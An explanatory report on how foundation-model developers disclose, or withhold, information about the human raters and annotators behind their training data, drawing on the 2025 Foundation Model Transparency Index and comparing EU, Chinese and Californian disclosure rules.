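An outsider can check a developer's explanation of its model only if the developer shares its records. In 2022, OpenAI published how many contractors rated InstructGPT's answers, how it screened them, what instructions it gave them and how often they agreed with one another. Three years later, researchers asked OpenAI who had supplied the human-made training data for its reasoning model o3, what instructions those people had followed and how much they were paid. OpenAI replied "Not disclosed" to each question, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

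The questions came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). A company can score up to 100 points, one for each indicator it satisfies. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies.

### Three indicators about people

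Three of the 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index concern people who create or label data for a model. To meet them, a company must name its five largest sources of new human-made data, publish the instructions it gave those sources, and describe its "data laborer practices". For the last, it must state what the workers at each source earn, in dollars or local currency, name any country where at least a quarter of them live, and describe how it protects them. The Index has no indicator for the number of raters, how the developer chose them or how often they agreed.

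The table shows how four companies answered in 2025.

| Company and model | Sources | Instructions | Pay, location and protections | Point for labour practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Its own teams and unnamed vendors | None published for this model | Wellbeing standards for vendors, but no pay or countries | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
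| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Withheld for security reasons | General guidance on giving instructions | General guidance, including pay above the local living wage | No |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | No new human-made data | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |

Midjourney, Mistral and xAI also received no point for labour practices, because they scored zero on all 12 indicators about acquiring data. On the same 12, AI21 Labs scored 11, Writer seven, Meta four, and Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek two each. These indicators also cover web crawling and licensed data, so a company can score fairly well while publishing little about workers.

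Google based its answer on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The guidance's five steps include running a pilot and giving workers verified instructions. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave no point because the answer described Google's general approach, not the people who worked on Gemini 2.5. That seems right, since complaints about training in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey suggest that a policy on instructions is weak evidence of what raters receive.

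IBM's point is less informative than it looks. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company acquired no new human-made data for Granite, so it had no labour practices to describe. But it licensed data from four suppliers, including one called Scale, presumably the data-labelling company Scale AI. For licensed data, the Index covers how the developer pays the supplier, but nobody has to report what the supplier paid its workers. IBM also used other companies' models to generate training examples for behaviour such as harmlessness. If human ratings had shaped those models, the raters' preferences could have reached Granite without IBM hiring any raters.

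A company can earn the point for labour practices by stating that it doesn't know its data workers' conditions. Rewarding that honesty is useful, but it means the point doesn't guarantee any information about raters, so an assessor has to read the company's answer as well as its score.

The Index credited Meta with disclosing its instructions for creating data in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. DeepSeek's report on V4 describes its human annotations as "minimal" and "diverse" but doesn't give the number of raters or the traits on which they differed, so a reader cannot tell what either word means.

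### Anthropic's section on crowd workers

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, have a section on crowd workers. In the passage for Claude 4, which Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces, Anthropic lists their tasks, such as choosing between answers. It commits to using only data-work platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working practices, and refers readers to its wellness standards for vendors. Its standard contract requires vendors to meet the minimum expectations in those standards, but only to "consider implementing" the best practices.

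A reader therefore learns what kinds of work the raters do and that some protections exist. The passage does not include:

- the number of workers, or how many judgements they made
- their countries, languages or qualifications
- how the platforms or Anthropic selected them
- the guidelines they followed
- how often they agreed, and what happened when they did not
- what they earned

Anthropic had published instructions for raters in earlier research, including Bai et al. (2022). CRFM gave no credit for these because it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them. This is a sensible rule for any assessor, since a company may have replaced the process an old paper describes.

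Anthropic's 2026 cards, including the one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, still include the section on crowd workers. The section is short, taking up less than a page in the cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Readers of Anthropic's simpler summaries learn even less about raters. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists the kinds of training data behind Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, such as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data. The lists omit the paid contractors and data-labelling services mentioned in the Claude 4 card. The summaries condense much longer cards, so the omission does not show that Anthropic stopped using contractors. But someone reading only a summary would not know that paid workers might have judged the model's answers.

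### Why the average score fell

The average Index score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. The Index also changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions, so the lower score alone does not show that companies became much more secretive. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, adapted 36 and kept nine. They made several stricter because companies had been earning points for disclosures that contained little useful information.

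The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, scored between 14 and 32. Nine companies took part in both years, and their scores fell by an average of only about five or six points. Roughly two thirds of the overall drop therefore comes from the change in companies, and some of the rest probably comes from the stricter indicators.

The companies' falling cooperation is better evidence of declining openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the Index team had to write them in 2025. The team could use only public information for its first draft, whereas a company that writes its own report can disclose something new. Anthropic did still comment on its scores.

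Wan and colleagues do not expect market pressure to fix many of these gaps, but they expect scores to rise in 2026 because of new legal duties in the EU. Any gain in transparency about raters will depend on whether those duties cover preference data and whether the public can read what developers disclose.

### What the law requires

The EU, China and California all have rules that can cover raters' work, but the rules differ in what they require and in who may see the information provided.

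| Rule | Who must write or explain | What it covers | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | Labelling procedures, origin and selection of data | Authorities, and outside assessors where the Act requires them |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Developer of a general-purpose model | Training process, and how the developer obtained and selected data | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
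| EU AI Act, Article 53, public summary | Developer of a general-purpose model | Training content, grouped by source | Anyone |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation that uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected, on request |
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI | Provider of a service to the public in China | Annotation rules, quality checks and training for annotators | Authorities during an inspection |
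| California's AB 2013 | Developer of a generative AI system offered to Californians | Summary of datasets, including types of labels | Anyone |

#### High-risk systems in the EU

Annex IV of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the record that someone assessing raters would want. It uses the term "datasheets" and lists labelling procedures among the things a provider must document before putting a high-risk system on the market. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and assessing whether someone can repay a loan.

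Article 10 sets rules for the data itself. Providers must manage data operations, including annotation and labelling, and state their assumptions about what the data should measure and represent. For a set of ratings, that could mean stating whether the label "harmful" measures company policy or public opinion, which is Coyne's question about the raters' role. Article 10 also requires data to be as free of errors as possible. This requirement suits ratings of facts, such as a medication dose, better than surveys of opinion, where disagreement is part of the finding.

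Most chatbots are not high-risk systems by themselves, but a tool built on one can be. Suppose a recruitment firm uses a general chatbot model to build a tool for ranking applicants. The firm has to document its tool, but it did not hire the raters who shaped the model. The model's developer must give the firm some information about the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. That duty does not explicitly require the developer to describe the raters or their guidelines, so the firm might have nothing to write about them.

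The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date of these rules for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 113 contains the start dates, so its current version will show whether they have changed.

#### General-purpose models in the EU

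The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have an extra two years to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission's power to fine developers was due to start on 2 August 2026. Developers must document the training process and explain how they obtained and selected the data. They can do this by filling in a form in the EU's code of practice, including a description of the methods and resources they used to annotate data.

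That wording covers preference ratings, because a comparison between two answers is a human annotation used in training, but it does not specify how much detail is enough. A lenient reader might accept "Contractors compared answers according to written guidelines", while a stricter one could ask for the guidelines and the number of contractors. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still document their models. Open-source models are exempt from this part of Article 53 unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

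The public cannot read this documentation, only the summary of training content, which covers more than the first stage of a model's training but groups all the data by source. In its summary for Gemma 4, Google had to say whether it trained on people's interactions with the model or with its other services, and whether it used synthetic data. Google stated that it uses chats with Gemini Apps to train AI models. In its summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported more than a million hours of audio and between 10,000 and a million hours of video.

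The form has no separate heading for paid raters' judgements. This is reasonable because the summary is meant largely to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, but it makes the summary a poor guide to whose preferences shaped a model. Because the summary lists data by volume and source, even an influential set of comparisons may barely appear in it.

#### Explanations for people affected by a decision

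Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a bank used such a system to refuse someone a loan, that person could ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

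The bank, not the developer of an underlying language model, owes this explanation. It could probably satisfy the request without mentioning raters, because the main elements of a loan decision are things like income and debts. Article 86 also doesn't give ordinary chatbot users a right to know why the chatbot used bullets or declined to answer. If the developer publishes nothing about its raters, those users have no obvious way to get a process explanation under the Act.

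#### Annotation rules in China

China regulates annotation more directly. Under Article 8 of its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, a company that uses annotation to develop generative AI must write clear, specific and workable rules for annotators. It must also train and supervise them, assess the quality of their work and check samples for accuracy. Article 19 requires companies to explain their annotation rules to authorities during an inspection. The measures do not distinguish preference ratings from other annotation, so they very probably cover preference ratings too.

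China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance in 2024 that annotators should pass an assessment before starting and that the person who labels an item should not also review it. The committee also said that at least one reviewer should approve each safety annotation, and that companies should allow enough time for each task. Too little time is a common complaint among American raters. A recommended national standard on the security of annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, followed in November 2025.

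These rules specify what good rating work involves better than the EU's do, but they do not make that work public. They also affect whose values reach the model. Companies' annotation rules must conform to the Interim Measures, which require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The state therefore helps set the guidelines, and raters who follow them are, in Coyne's terms, an extension of both the state and the company.

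#### California's public summary

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022, with exceptions for uses such as national security. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it should cover preference ratings used to tune a chatbot.

The summary must include the sources or owners of datasets, their purpose, their approximate size and, for labelled data, the types of labels. A developer could meet these requirements by stating that it used between 100,000 and a million human comparisons to improve helpfulness. Readers would then know that the ratings existed, which some current summaries do not reveal. But the law does not require developers to disclose who gave the ratings, what instructions they followed or what they earned.

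The invented batch of medication ratings shows how much these rules differ. A Californian could learn that the developer had bought labels of "correct", "incorrect" and "unsure" for answers about medicines. The EU's AI Office could ask how the pharmacists had annotated the data. If the service operated in China, an inspector there could ask for both versions of the guidelines. None of them would necessarily learn that the first 200 answers were not re-rated after the rule about maximum doses changed.

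### Trade secrets and security

Anthropic and Google give different reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 Index, Anthropic explained each time that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google justified not naming its sources of human-made data by arguing that details about training data could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate it.

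Google's concern is plausible for some details. If attackers knew which vendor supplied a developer's raters, they could apply for work there and submit bad ratings. Publishing every safety guideline could also help users find requests that the guidelines don't cover. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a third of the raters live in Kenya or that the median rater earns $18 an hour.

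The commercial argument for secrecy also depends on what information is withheld. A company may have spent years developing guidelines and rubrics that a competitor could copy quickly. Approximate numbers of raters and their agreement rates would reveal much less. OpenAI published both for InstructGPT, which shows that such information can be useful to outsiders without a full release of the data. The market was smaller then, so publishing the same information now could still harm a company commercially.

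Wan and colleagues found that companies' choices explain much of the variation in openness. In every large group of indicators about resources such as data and computing power, at least one company scored zero and another at least 90%. The openness of IBM, the top scorer, weakens the claim that nobody in the industry can disclose more. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and reported no new human-made data, so its example is little evidence of how much work it would take to describe thousands of raters.

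A developer with good reason to withhold information can often share it in another form. The options below are judgements about what would work for rating data, because the reasons companies give for withholding information are mostly too general to test.

| Information | Main reason for caution | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters, countries and pay | Rivals may compete for the same workers | Publish ranges |
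| Names of vendors | Attackers could infiltrate a vendor | Name them to an auditor or regulator |
| Guidelines | Rivals could copy them, and users could look for gaps | Publish priorities and general rules, and withhold sensitive examples |
| Agreement and exclusions | Readers may treat all disagreement as error | Publish results by topic, with an explanation |
| Individual ratings | Raters' privacy and the value of the data | Give approved researchers access under a contract |

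OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 already puts hours of audio and video into three broad bands, and a developer could do the same for the number of raters or comparisons. A statement such as "between 1,000 and 10,000 raters, most of them in the United States, India and the Philippines" would let readers see whose judgements were missing while revealing little about the developer's methods.

Auditors can examine material that developers do not publish. IBM gave the audit firm Schellman direct access to Granite's training data while the firm checked IBM against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But having access does not show what an auditor examined. An audit of management procedures could confirm that a company has a process for approving guidelines without testing whether raters understood them. To audit rating data, an auditor would need to trace a sample of training examples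 back to individual ratings and guideline versions, interview some raters without their managers, and publish what it checked.

Developers could also disclose information about raters to regulators. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the documents they receive, so secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information from them than from the public. However, users and raters would have to trust the regulator to ask good questions. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing a list of the topics its confidential documentation covers.

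Contracts can make disclosure unnecessarily difficult. The Index gives companies the point for licensed-data compensation if a contract forbids them to reveal the terms, and IBM used this exception for one of its suppliers. A developer that wants to publish raters' pay should therefore secure the right to do so in its vendor contract before work starts.

### Questions for an assessor

Someone judging a developer's account of its raters can start with these questions.

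- **Does it describe this model?** A research paper from 2022 or a general policy on fair pay is only background unless the developer confirms that it applied the same process here.
- **Who were the raters?** Look for an approximate number, their main countries and languages, how the developer or vendor chose them, and what they earned. For factual work, check their qualifications.
- **What did the developer ask them to judge?** The account should state whether they applied company policy, supplied evidence or had authority to decide, and should include the guidelines or at least their order of priorities.
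- **What happened when they disagreed?** An agreement figure needs the name of the measure, the rule for combining ratings and the number of ratings removed. The developer should also say who could overrule the raters.
- **Does it include indirect sources?** Licensed ratings, users' votes, models acting as judges and training examples from other models can all bring in preferences from people the developer never hired.
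- **What is missing, and why?** "We used no raters", "our vendor did not tell us" and "we will not disclose this" are three different answers. A reason for secrecy should fit the particular detail withheld.
- **Who checked it?** An outside audit counts for more if the auditor saw individual ratings and spoke to raters than if it reviewed only the company's written procedures.
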